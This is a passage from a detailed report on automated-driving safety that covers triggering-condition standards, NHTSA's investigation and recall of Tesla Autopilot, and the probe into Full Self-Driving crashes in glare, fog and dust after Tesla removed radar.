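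Finally, a developer can miss the condition after release. A taxi that touches the chain at low speed may return to its depot with a scratched bumper. If the company repairs the bumper without finding the cause, its engineers never learn about the chain. UL 4600 and the clause that ISO added in 2022 both include feedback from the field to catch such cases.

How to classify the failure depends on where the plastic chain dropped out of the process. If the list entry was too broad to prompt a test, the developer effectively missed the condition. If the team scored it as rare, minor or the driver's responsibility, the developer accepted it, perhaps without much thought. A speed limit that worked only with the plastic chain would be an inadequate fix.

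### Comparing crashes before and after

The following table shows when some of the conditions in this history appeared in print. The entries for the standards come from their introductions, definitions and scope statements. The annexes to ISO 21448 contain further guidance on scenarios.

| Date | Document | Examples of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | ISO/PAS 21448 | Weather, other road users, a road sign mistaken for a vehicle, an inattentive Level 2 driver |
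| January 2019 | Koopman and Fratrik's paper | Glare, floods, construction zones, stationary vehicles, farm equipment, children, people crossing far from an intersection |
| June 2022 | ISO 21448 | Weather, other road users, inattention, a driver who wrongly believes the system is on |
| March 2023 | UL 4600, third edition | Unforecast snow, missing lane markings, crowds and fire hoses at the scene of a fire |

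The crashes in Williston, Culver City and Tempe happened before any of these documents appeared. ISO published the interim specification seven weeks before the Delray Beach crash, too late to influence the design of a car already on the road. For these crashes, owner's manuals, earlier incidents and research are fairer evidence of what developers could have known.

ISO 21448 had been available for more than a year when the Warrenton and Cruise crashes happened in 2023. Cruise could also have used UL 4600, which had been out for more than three years. UL's *Intent and key principles* dates the release of a review draft to October 2019, so developers could study the approach before the first edition was published.

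A document may predate a crash and still not have led a team to the right condition. Koopman and Fratrik listed injured people and the safety of emergency responders after a mishap. Both relate to the crash in which the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, but neither describes a person trapped under a car that is about to pull over. Glare is a clearer case because they named it among the environmental conditions and also mentioned visibility, lighting and the minimum illumination that cameras need.

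### Methods for finding new conditions

Starting from a taxonomy can make a list of triggering conditions more complete. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, built a database of potential triggering conditions from categories in ISO 21448 and a British standard. The categories narrow from environmental conditions to weather, then snow, then heavy snow.

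They applied the database to the emergency brake of a driverless robot with four lidars. The basic scenario was a straight, dry road with a stationary object at the end, and they added one condition at a time. By their formula, a robot travelling at 50 km/h must start braking about 40 metres from the object. They judged that heavy snow could reduce the lidars' range too much for the robot to stop in time, and suggested adding radar. Heavy fog could cause needless braking, and heavy rain could lengthen the stopping distance.

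Adding one condition at a time makes the cause of a failure easier to identify, but it misses failures that occur only when conditions combine. Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues (2023), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite*, extended the approach to combinations such as heavy snow at night, but acknowledged that the real world contains too many conditions to list manually. A taxonomy also helps only with conditions that fit one of its categories, and developers could easily overlook a chain within the category "roadside structures".

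Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), at Bosch and the University of Kaiserslautern, instead used a system's errors to look for conditions that experts had left out. For *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, they collected data from four lidars on a car's roof, mostly on European highways. They then compared the objects a neural network detected with the objects labeled in the data.

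Two experts first drew a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which variables influence others and with what probabilities. In this network, the chance of an object going undetected depended on reflections, whether something blocked the lidar's view of it, and whether part of it lay outside the field of view. Weather affected detection indirectly, through lighting and the state of the road. The researchers estimated the probabilities from 80 per cent of the data and searched the rest for scenes that fit the network poorly. They flagged a scene if more than 5 per cent of its objects had results among the rarest 5 per cent.

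This left an average of 3.68 per cent of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine. For undetected objects, the experts looked at 62 scenes. They found at least one possible triggering condition in 33 and no new explanation in the other 29. The researchers then added three of the suggestions to the diagram one at a time and checked whether the number of badly explained scenes fell.

Traffic density reduced the number by about 25 per cent, so the experts accepted it as a triggering condition. Vehicle state (parked, stopped or moving) increased the number by 29 per cent, and the experts rejected it. One possible reason is that a lidar measures an object's shape and position directly, whereas early cruise-control radars relied on motion to separate a vehicle from its background. The comparison between highways and urban roads was inconclusive because 199,645 data points came from highways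 and only 863 from urban roads.

The experts also noticed cars loaded on trailers in five scenes and construction in two, but could not test either condition because the data had no labels for them. Developers would most want to find unusual objects like these, so the method's dependence on labels is a serious limit. It would be even worse for the chain, because if labellers marked vehicles and pedestrians but not chains, a lidar system could miss every chain without any error being recorded.

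Rabe (2026) notes that ISO 21448 still lacks explicit support for managing datasets. One team can therefore correctly list chains as a triggering condition in the safety analysis while another trains the detector on images that contain no chains.

### What the standards require and what outsiders can see

Hoss and colleagues describe UL 4600 as a voluntary industry standard and found that neither it nor the 2019 ISO specification prescribed concrete perception tests. UL 4600 also sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. Developers can therefore use different sensors and designs, but two companies can also follow the same standard and reach different conclusions about the same chain.

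NHTSA's 2017 guidance, which Hoss and colleagues also reviewed, left manufacturers to choose and document their own safety processes. A United Nations regulation on Level 3 lane keeping is stricter. It requires a manufacturer to demonstrate compliance to a technical service, an organisation that assesses vehicles for approval. The sensors must cover a minimum field of view, and the system must detect conditions that reduce it. The technical service chooses the details of the test scenarios, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare only for easy versions of them.

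A company can follow UL 4600 closely without publishing the technical contents of its safety case, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) by Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard. The assessor must be independent but can work for the same company. Fratrik and Nneji listed Uber's self-driving unit and Argo AI among the standard's industry supporters in 2020, but this does not show whether either company completed an assessment or what the results were.

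Developers publish little of this analysis, so outsiders usually have to infer whether a developer missed a condition or accepted it. If an automated taxi hits a chain, a test report or severity score written before the collision would show which happened, but a later software update would not, because the developer could have learned about the condition from the collision.

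## Relying on the driver to catch failures: the Autopilot investigation, 2021–2024

Developers of Level 2 systems assume that an attentive driver will catch what the software misses. From August 2021 to April 2024, NHTSA investigated how well that assumption held for Autopilot. The investigation began with eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. This triggering condition was already known, since carmakers had warned owners about stopped vehicles for years and a Tesla on Autopilot had hit a fire truck in Culver City in 2018.

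### How an assumed driver changes the numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a car on a Level 2 system meets a stopped vehicle in its lane once every 10,000 miles and mishandles 1 per cent of these encounters. The system then fails once every million miles. If drivers catch 99 per cent of the failures, there is one crash per 100 million miles, compared with one per 10 million miles if they catch 90 per cent.

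A company willing to accept one such crash per 50 million miles could release the same software on the first assumption but not on the second, because drivers must catch at least 98 per cent of failures to keep crashes within that limit. Engineers can test how often the software mishandles a stopped vehicle by driving at dummy cars on a track. It is much harder to find out whether ordinary owners will catch 98 failures in 100 or only 95.

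Tests with attentive drivers can badly underestimate crash risk. Suppose the system fails once every million miles and every failure the driver misses causes a crash. Suppose also that owners watch the road 90 per cent of the time, catching 99.9 per cent of failures when they are watching but only 10 per cent when they are not. They would catch about 91 per cent of failures overall and crash once every 11 million miles. A company that had tested only attentive drivers would expect one crash per billion miles, underestimating the risk by a factor of about 90. It could list the triggering condition, leave the software unchanged and still calculate an acceptable risk.

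### The 956 crashes

NHTSA upgraded its preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, in June 2022. The analysis covered about two million Teslas and took more than 22 months, compared with the agency's target of 18. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use at or shortly before impact.

Investigators examined the crashes in two sets. For 446 crashes between early 2018 and August 2022, they used event data recorders, software logs and video from the cars' cameras. Tesla reported the other 510 over the following year under NHTSA's crash-reporting order. For these, investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written descriptions and had video and logs for only some.

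| Group | First set | Second set | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Car left the road after losing grip | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer, apparently by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside: too little information | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| Set aside: another vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
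| Set aside: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Set aside: test version of Full Self-Driving | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Set aside: other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA therefore set aside 489 crashes and based its findings on the remaining 467. Some of the excluded crashes may still have involved a failure by Autopilot. For example, the Williston and Delray Beach crashes both began when a truck driver failed to yield, but the Tesla did not respond to the truck in either case.

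The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. They include the Warrenton crash and one in North Carolina in March 2023, in which a Model Y travelling at highway speed seriously injured a minor getting off a school bus.

For 109 of the frontal crashes in the first set, investigators had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. It was visible for two to five seconds in 42 crashes and for less than two seconds in eight.

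Five seconds is usually enough time for a driver to stop before hitting a stationary object. A car at 70 mph covers about 156 metres in that time, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 109 metres to stop. With three seconds, the same driver would still hit the object, but at about 35 mph instead of 70.

NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), states that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or mitigate all 211 frontal crashes. This claim goes further than the published timing data, which cover about half of those crashes. For the eight crashes in which the hazard was visible for less than two seconds, NHTSA's analysis suggests that a driver might only have been able to make the crash less severe.

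NHTSA also checked what the drivers did in 135 crashes. In 82 per cent, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78 per cent, the driver steered that late or not at all. If the 59 crashes with long-visible hazards are among these 135, the driver must have braked late or not at all in at least 35 of those 59.

NHTSA found that these drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". Tesla judged attention by steering torque, which is at best evidence that a driver's hands are on the wheel. A camera that follows the driver's eyes, like the one Ford uses, measures something closer to attention.

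In another group of 111 crashes, the driver apparently turned the wheel and switched off Autosteer without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. In the first set, 43 of the 55 such crashes happened within five seconds of the override. These drivers were mistaken about which parts of the system were still on, which engineers call mode confusion.

In the 145 low-grip crashes, mostly on wet or similarly slippery roads, the car generally left its lane almost as soon as it lost grip. Even an attentive driver could have done little by then. The driver would have had to slow down or switch off Autopilot earlier, so these crashes are better evidence about where people used the system than about how quickly they reacted.

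### What a sample of crashes omits

If Autopilot missed a stopped fire truck and the driver braked in time, there was no crash for NHTSA to review. The sample therefore omits every case in which the driver prevented a crash, and there may have been many.

For this reason, no one can use the sample to estimate how often drivers catch failures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Autopilot failed dangerously 10,000 times. There would be 100 crashes if drivers caught 99 per cent of the failures and 1,000 if they caught 90 per cent. In both cases, most of the drivers who crashed would have braked late or not at all, because most of those who braked early would have avoided a crash. A figure like NHTSA's 82 per cent could therefore occur with either catch rate.

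For the same reason, the figure does not mean that 82 per cent of Autopilot users were inattentive. Many people who hit a stopped car while driving manually probably brake late too, and NHTSA published no comparable figure for them.

The sample also omits some crashes, since Tesla's data mostly cover those that set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags deployed in only 18 per cent of the crashes that US police reported in 2021. A poor mobile signal or a damaged antenna can also stop a car's data from reaching Tesla. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned about from these data.

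The lack of data on crashes that drivers prevented does not undermine NHTSA's conclusion about the design. The agency was asking whether Autopilot's controls did enough to keep drivers engaged, and dozens of drivers met Tesla's engagement criteria but still hit things that had been in view for five seconds or more. A large number of prevented crashes would show that many other drivers were paying attention, but they might have been doing so without any help from Tesla's monitoring.

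The rescues matter more for judging how serious the problem was or whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. Tesla could try to count them by searching its logs for cases where Autopilot was on and the driver braked or swerved shortly before reaching an obstacle. In some of those cases the car would have acted itself a moment later, so the count would need careful checking.

Regulators still do not routinely collect this information. In June 2026, two senators urged NHTSA to expand its crash-reporting order, complaining that it did not cover near-misses or require companies to report the distance their vehicles travelled (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Their main concern was Tesla's safety claims for Full Self-Driving, but the same gaps make it hard to measure how well drivers supervise any Level 2 system.

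### Why rare failures are harder to catch

At one failure per million miles, an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year on the system would experience one about every 83 years. Most owners would never see the car miss a stopped vehicle, so they would get no practice at taking over. Each uneventful trip would also give them another reason to think they could safely look away, as Uber's operator in Tempe may have concluded after 73 trips on the same route.

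A failure can be hard to recognise when it happens. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a paper on displays that might help drivers supervise Level 2 cars, deals with silent failures, in which the system misinterprets the road and so does not prompt the driver to take over. The first sign may be that the car has not begun to slow down. A driver used to the car braking by itself may wait a moment to see whether it will.

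That moment can determine whether the car stops in time. At 70 mph, a stationary vehicle four seconds ahead is about 125 metres away. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard can stop before reaching it. If the driver first waits one second for the car to act, the car will hit the vehicle at about 35 mph.

Experiments support parts of this explanation. In 2009, Merat and Jamson found that drivers using automation responded to critical events much later than people driving manually, even with an audible request to take over. In 2014, Merat and colleagues found that drivers looked less at the centre of the road during automated driving and became more tired as the level of automation rose. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on alerts that drivers can feel, summarises both studies. In another experiment, cited in *From Awareness to Intent*, lane keeping failed without warning, and drivers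 busy with another task responded more slowly and left their lane more often.

These results show that automation and distraction slow drivers' responses, but they do not isolate the effect of how rarely the system fails. To isolate it, researchers would have to vary the failure rate and keep everything else the same, and they could not come close to a realistic rate. At one failure per million miles, a participant driving at 60 mph would spend about 16,700 hours in a simulator, or roughly eight years of full-time work, for each expected failure.

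Researchers therefore make failures common in their experiments. In the experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the automation failed silently in every automated trial. The simulated car followed a path towards a possible side collision with one of two motorcycles, and participants had to intervene to prevent it. The researchers had warned them that the system was still in development and might cause collisions by misdetecting objects.

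That design suited the study's purpose, which was to examine how people intervene. But a developer who relied on a catch rate from trials like these would probably overestimate how often owners catch real failures, because a participant who has just heard such a warning is probably more alert than a commuter whose car has worked well for three years.

The claim that the rarity of failures itself makes drivers worse at catching them is therefore partly an inference from these findings and from the older vigilance research that Bainbridge cited in 1983. If it is right, better software may bring less benefit than developers expect. Suppose engineers reduce the mishandling rate in the first example from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so the system fails once every 10 million miles. If drivers respond by watching less, and their catch rate falls from 99 to 90 per cent, the crash rate stays at one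 per 100 million miles.

### Autopilot and other carmakers' systems

Every Level 2 system relies on its driver, so NHTSA also examined whether Autopilot was unusual. It requested technical information from other carmakers and tested some of their cars. The agency looked at how much control each system took, where it would operate, what it could detect, how easily the driver could turn it on and how it kept the driver involved.

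NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak driver engagement system with a driving system that took a lot of control and would operate in many places. Weak engagement checks might have been tolerable if the driving system had done little and worked on few roads, since the driver would still have had plenty to do. A more capable system needs stronger checks because it gives the driver more reason to relax.

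NHTSA found that Autopilot responded to manual steering differently from the other cars it tested. When drivers of those cars turned the wheel, the car suspended lane centring and then resumed it automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's input and then switched Autosteer off, so a driver who steered slightly away from a truck in the next lane had to turn Autosteer back on. The agency concluded that this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The design may also have contributed to the 111 crashes in which drivers cancelled Autosteer by accident.

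NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control and might lead drivers to trust the system too much. That effect is plausible, but the agency gave no measurement of it. Other carmakers generally chose words such as "assist" or "team" for their systems' names.

NHTSA said it based the finding on the circumstances of the crashes, such as how long the hazard was visible, and not on a simple comparison of crash rates. Tesla would have more reported crashes than its competitors even if its cars crashed no more often, because its cars automatically sent it data on many crashes, while most of the other companies learned about crashes mainly when customers filed claims.

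In 2017, NHTSA had judged that Tesla's safeguards dealt adequately with inattentive drivers. But in 2024 it wrote that the gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Tesla's engineers had considered inattentive drivers before the Williston investigation ended, and the company had tried to address the problem with warnings and lockouts. NHTSA now considered those safeguards inadequate.

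### Recall 23V-838

NHTSA met with Tesla from October to early December 2023 to discuss its tentative conclusions. On December 5, Tesla decided to recall all 2,031,220 US cars equipped with Autosteer. Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but also that it did not concur with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. The filing is therefore weak evidence that Tesla had changed its mind about the design.

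NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five parts of the remedy, which Tesla delivered as a software update:

- Drivers could choose to turn on Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this setting, accidentally overriding the steering also switched off cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably.
- The car checked the driver's attention more strictly when approaching traffic controls away from highways.
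- It monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
- Drivers lost access to Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera was available.
- In the Model 3 and Model Y, attention warnings became larger and moved higher on the screen.

All five parts concern the driver, and none improves the car's ability to detect a stopped fire truck or a crossing trailer. In the terms of the first example, Tesla was trying to raise the driver's catch rate while leaving the failure rate unchanged.

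The remedy still let drivers use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, although with more checks on their attention.

### The recall query

On April 25, 2024, the day it closed EA22-002, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24-009, to assess whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites concerns about crashes after the update and about the agency's own preliminary tests. The agency had identified 20 crashes of cars with the remedy installed, none with recorded injuries. Nine were frontal crashes, six followed a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override.

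Those 20 crashes show that the remedy did not eliminate any of the three types, but not whether it reduced them. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month, compared with between four and five a month in the four and a half months after the recall. The apparent improvement is unreliable because Tesla did not update every car at once and NHTSA's count was preliminary.

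In one test condition, NHTSA could not find any difference in when warnings began between cars with and without the remedy, which gave it a more direct reason for doubt. Tesla had also made the single-pull setting optional for existing owners, who had to find it in a menu and could switch it off again. The company had already changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that followed activation.

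NHTSA also asked Tesla why it had not treated two software updates, released outside the recall, as part of a safety defect remedy. One was meant to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, when a car's tyres ride up on a film of water. The other addressed high-speed collisions in lanes that become turn lanes. The agency had told Tesla about both conditions before the recall.

In its information request, NHTSA asked for some of the data missing from the original crash review. It asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven with Autopilot on, counting cars with and without the remedy separately, and how many miles had been driven without Autopilot. It also asked how many hands-on-wheel warnings drivers had received and whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes parts of the remedy would prevent. With complete crash counts, NHTSA could use the mileage to compare crash rates before and after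 the remedy.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars by the end of 2025, nearly 99 per cent of those recalled. When NHTSA began a separate evaluation of Full Self-Driving in October 2025, CBT News' *Tesla faces new U.S. safety probe over FSD software* listed Autopilot among the systems already under investigation, so the recall query was probably still open. The query's status in late 2026 is unclear.

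## Camera-only driving in glare, fog and dust, 2021–2026

Tesla's Autopilot recall was meant to keep drivers attentive, but even an attentive driver may not realise that the car's cameras can no longer detect the vehicle ahead. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating this problem in Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, after crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Tesla had begun to drop radar in 2021, although these conditions affect radar much less than cameras.

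### How glare, fog and dust hide a vehicle

A camera detects a vehicle by contrast, the difference in brightness between the vehicle and its background. A low sun reduces that contrast. Pixels pointing at the sun reach their maximum value, which erases detail in that part of the image. Sunlight also scatters inside the lens and off dirt on the windscreen, spreading a bright haze over the rest.

Suppose the back of a car has a brightness of 50 units and the road behind it has a brightness of 100, so the contrast is 50 per cent. If scattered light adds 900 units to both, the values become 950 and 1,000, and the contrast drops to 5 per cent. A shorter exposure keeps the pixels below their maximum, but it dims the car, the road and the haze by the same proportion, so the contrast stays at 5 per cent.

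Fog droplets scatter light from the car ahead away from the camera and scatter other light into it. Contrast falls exponentially with distance, as e^(−βd), where d is the distance and β depends on the thickness of the fog. By a common definition, visibility is the distance at which an object keeps only 5 per cent of its contrast. If visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps about 22 per cent of its contrast. A visibility of 100 metres is shorter than the 109 metres a driver needs to stop from 70 mph.

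Dust has a similar effect but can appear much more suddenly. At 70 mph, a car reaches a dust cloud 100 metres ahead in just over three seconds.

### What radar adds

Radar waves at 77 GHz are about 400 times as long as a typical fog droplet is wide, so they pass through fog and most dust with little loss. The sun emits too little energy at that frequency to blind a radar. Radar can therefore keep measuring the distance and speed of a moving car after a camera has lost it. Heavy rain weakens the signal more because raindrops are much larger.

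Radar cannot read lane markings or traffic lights, and pedestrians reflect its waves weakly. Older car radars were also poor at distinguishing a stopped vehicle from a bridge. In fog, such a radar would help most in detecting a moving vehicle ahead.

The benefit also depends on how the software combines the sensors. In the Tesla that crashed at Williston, the emergency brake acted only if the camera and radar agreed. Under that rule, if fog hid a car from the camera, the brake would not act even if the radar tracked the car. Braking on radar alone would bring back false alarms for bridges. A more cautious option is to treat the disagreement as a sign that the camera's view is poor, and to slow down and alert the driver.

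### How software can detect a poor view

A camera-only car has to judge visibility mainly from its images. The software can count pixels at their maximum value, measure the sharpness of edges or check how far ahead it can follow the lane markings. Developers can also train a classifier on labelled images of fog, glare and dust. It scores each new image and triggers a response if the score exceeds a set threshold. Tesla's "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker" seem to work this way, since NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for their training data, thresholds and numbers of correct and false detections.

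If the software checks ten times a second and misjudges one clear view in 100,000, the driver gets a false alert about every three hours. Raising the alert threshold makes false alerts rarer, but the software then misses more real fog. Waiting for several poor images in a row also reduces false alerts but delays real ones. At 70 mph, a driver needs at least 3.5 seconds' warning to stop before a stationary object. NHTSA asked Tesla how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and disengage.

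Slowing by 10 mph unnecessarily is less disruptive than handing control to the driver unnecessarily. With visibility of 50 metres, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds can stop in time from about 40 mph. A camera-only car could therefore drive safely in some fog if it judged the visibility correctly and slowed down enough.

### Tesla's reasons for removing radar

Tesla announced in May 2021 that it would stop fitting radar to new cars, and soon began disabling radar in cars already on the road. According to Just Auto's summary of a Washington Post investigation, Elon Musk argued that eight cameras should be enough. The Post reported that some engineers were "aghast" and asked a trusted former executive how to talk him out of it. Without radar, raindrops or bright sunlight on the cameras could cause basic perception errors and lead to crashes. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers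 Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* quotes the Post as saying that Musk was unconvinced and overruled the engineers.

In private messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk wrote that Tesla's vision software had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". He expected cameras alone to be safer than cameras with the radar then available. He conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, replied that such radar did exist, and Musk did not answer that point.

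The argument is plausible for the older radars that raised false alarms at bridges. If removing them had reduced noise overall, needless braking should have become rarer, but complaints about it rose sharply at first. Carscoops reports 107 complaints over three months, compared with 34 in the 22 months before the removal, or about 23 times as many per month.

From February 2022, NHTSA investigated needless braking in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. Owners typically reported that their cars slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead, often in sunshine and among shadows. NHTSA wrote in its closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with the transition" to cameras alone. It also noted that complaints had coincided with a recall and press coverage, so publicity may explain part of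 the increase in complaints.

Tesla released two updates in early 2022 to reduce needless braking. The number of incidents NHTSA counted fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency found no crashes and closed the case without requiring any action. Tesla was therefore able to reduce needless braking without radar, although software that brakes for fewer things may also miss more real hazards. In its request about FSD, NHTSA asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had caused more missed detections.

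### The nine crashes

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24-031 in response to four crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of reduced visibility. In one crash the Tesla killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused a reported injury.

The evaluation took 17 months, more than twice the agency's eight-month target. By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, still with one death. Its closing summary, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), said that FSD had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar would have helped most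 if those vehicles were moving, but NHTSA does not say whether they were.

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024. The next day, the company began developing an update to its degradation detection system, the software that checks for a poor camera view. This timing suggests that the crash prompted the update.

The seven-month delay in reporting is harder to explain. In a separate audit, NHTSA (2025) found that Tesla had submitted many crash reports months after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of the company receiving notice. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. If the same problem delayed the report of the fatal crash, the engineers who could change the software may not have learned of the death for seven months.

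Tesla estimated that the update, if installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes. The estimate is cautious, because an earlier alert could affect a crash without preventing it. It also implies that the update would not have affected the other six.

There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

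On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26-002. The opening notice, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million cars and lists six more incidents for review. NHTSA was concerned about both the original and updated degradation detection systems, but did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

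The defect NHTSA alleged in 2024 was a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026, the agency had narrowed it to a failure to detect a degraded view and warn the driver. Tesla could correct that defect with earlier and more reliable alerts, without putting radar back in its cars.

### The July 2026 request and "Radar Saves Us"

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. One asked for the emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments connected with "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA wrote that the document appeared particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system in the conditions of the nine crashes.

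NHTSA also asked about a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have wanted to make frequent alerts less annoying, but a silent yellow message is easier to miss. The agency thought drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene.

NHTSA listed 15 public statements and asked whether each implied that the system was more capable than it was. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to someone who said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes either statement has less reason to take over when visibility worsens.

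In April 2025, Tesla announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If this means that the software uses the sensor's raw readings, it could preserve detail that normal image processing discards. It could not recover detail from pixels already at their maximum, and it would do little about fog or dust. NHTSA asked Tesla for the test results and for its assessment of whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

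The answers were originally due on August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us" and photon counting. No public version of Tesla's answer about "Radar Saves Us" seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

Much of the evidence may remain confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla sought confidential treatment for all of an earlier response. In March 2026, Tesla requested the same treatment for marked data on eight reported incidents (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). A month later, a federal judge ruled that NHTSA could withhold Tesla's crash narratives and its hardware and software versions, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute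 Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). Without the software versions, outsiders cannot tell whether a car that crashed had the update.

The investigation was probably still open in early December, but the evidence is thin. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese site Sina Finance, described the investigation as current on December 5. The article also reports that version 15 of FSD, released in November, changed how the car controls its speed in bad weather. If so, Tesla had begun to address the car's driving in poor visibility as well as its warnings. NHTSA aims to complete an engineering analysis within 18 months, which in this case means by September 2027.

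### Did Tesla accept the condition?

Tesla knew about the risks of glare and fog when it began the move to cameras alone. Carmakers had warned about poor visibility in their manuals for years, and Koopman and Fratrik had listed glare in January 2019, more than two years before Tesla removed radar. The best evidence is the degradation detection system Tesla developed as it began this move. It would have had no reason to build the system without knowing that road conditions could impair the cameras.

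Tesla therefore gave up a sensor that could help in these conditions and relied on the detection software and the driver to compensate. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software warned the driver too late or not at all, so it did not adequately make up for the missing sensor. The update begun in June 2024 also looks inadequate, at least as Tesla described it to NHTSA, because the company thought it was relevant to only three of the nine crashes. As with the Autopilot crashes, these nine do not show how often the software worked.

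Removing radar could still have been reasonable if cameras alone made the cars safer overall. Tesla's published figures do not show whether that happened, because they compare driving with and without Autopilot rather than cars with and without radar, and they do not separate fog from clear weather. In one quarter, Tesla recorded one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag.

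Tesla may have better evidence, because it disabled radar in cars that had been using it. It could compare those cars before and after the change, in similar weather and allowing for other software updates. NHTSA has asked Tesla for tests in reduced visibility from before and after the 2021 transition, and for the distances at which FSD detects objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not by weather, so those totals alone will not give a crash rate in fog.

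Even if cameras alone proved safer overall, Tesla could have kept their benefits in clear conditions while making the car slow down, or preventing the system from engaging, when visibility was poor. Musk's statement that FSD can operate in all conditions suggests he saw no need for such a limit.

"Radar Saves Us" could strengthen the evidence that Tesla knowingly accepted the risk. Electrek infers from the title that it "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar catches situations cameras miss. That is a guess, and the title would also suit one engineer's argument for keeping radar, which would be weaker evidence than test results. If the document predates May 2021, Tesla had it when it decided to remove radar, but if it dates from after November 2023, it could not have warned Tesla before the fatal crash. NHTSA has asked Tesla to supply the author and original creation date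 of every document it submits.

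## Driverless cars and unusual objects, 2023–2025

Tesla can respond to poor visibility with better alerts because its cars have a driver. Cruise, Alphabet's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox ran robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat, so the software had to handle every object in the road. Their cars hit a city bus, a towed pickup, a utility pole and several chains and gates. The main public evidence of what went wrong is the recall filings, although each company wrote its own.

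### An articulated bus

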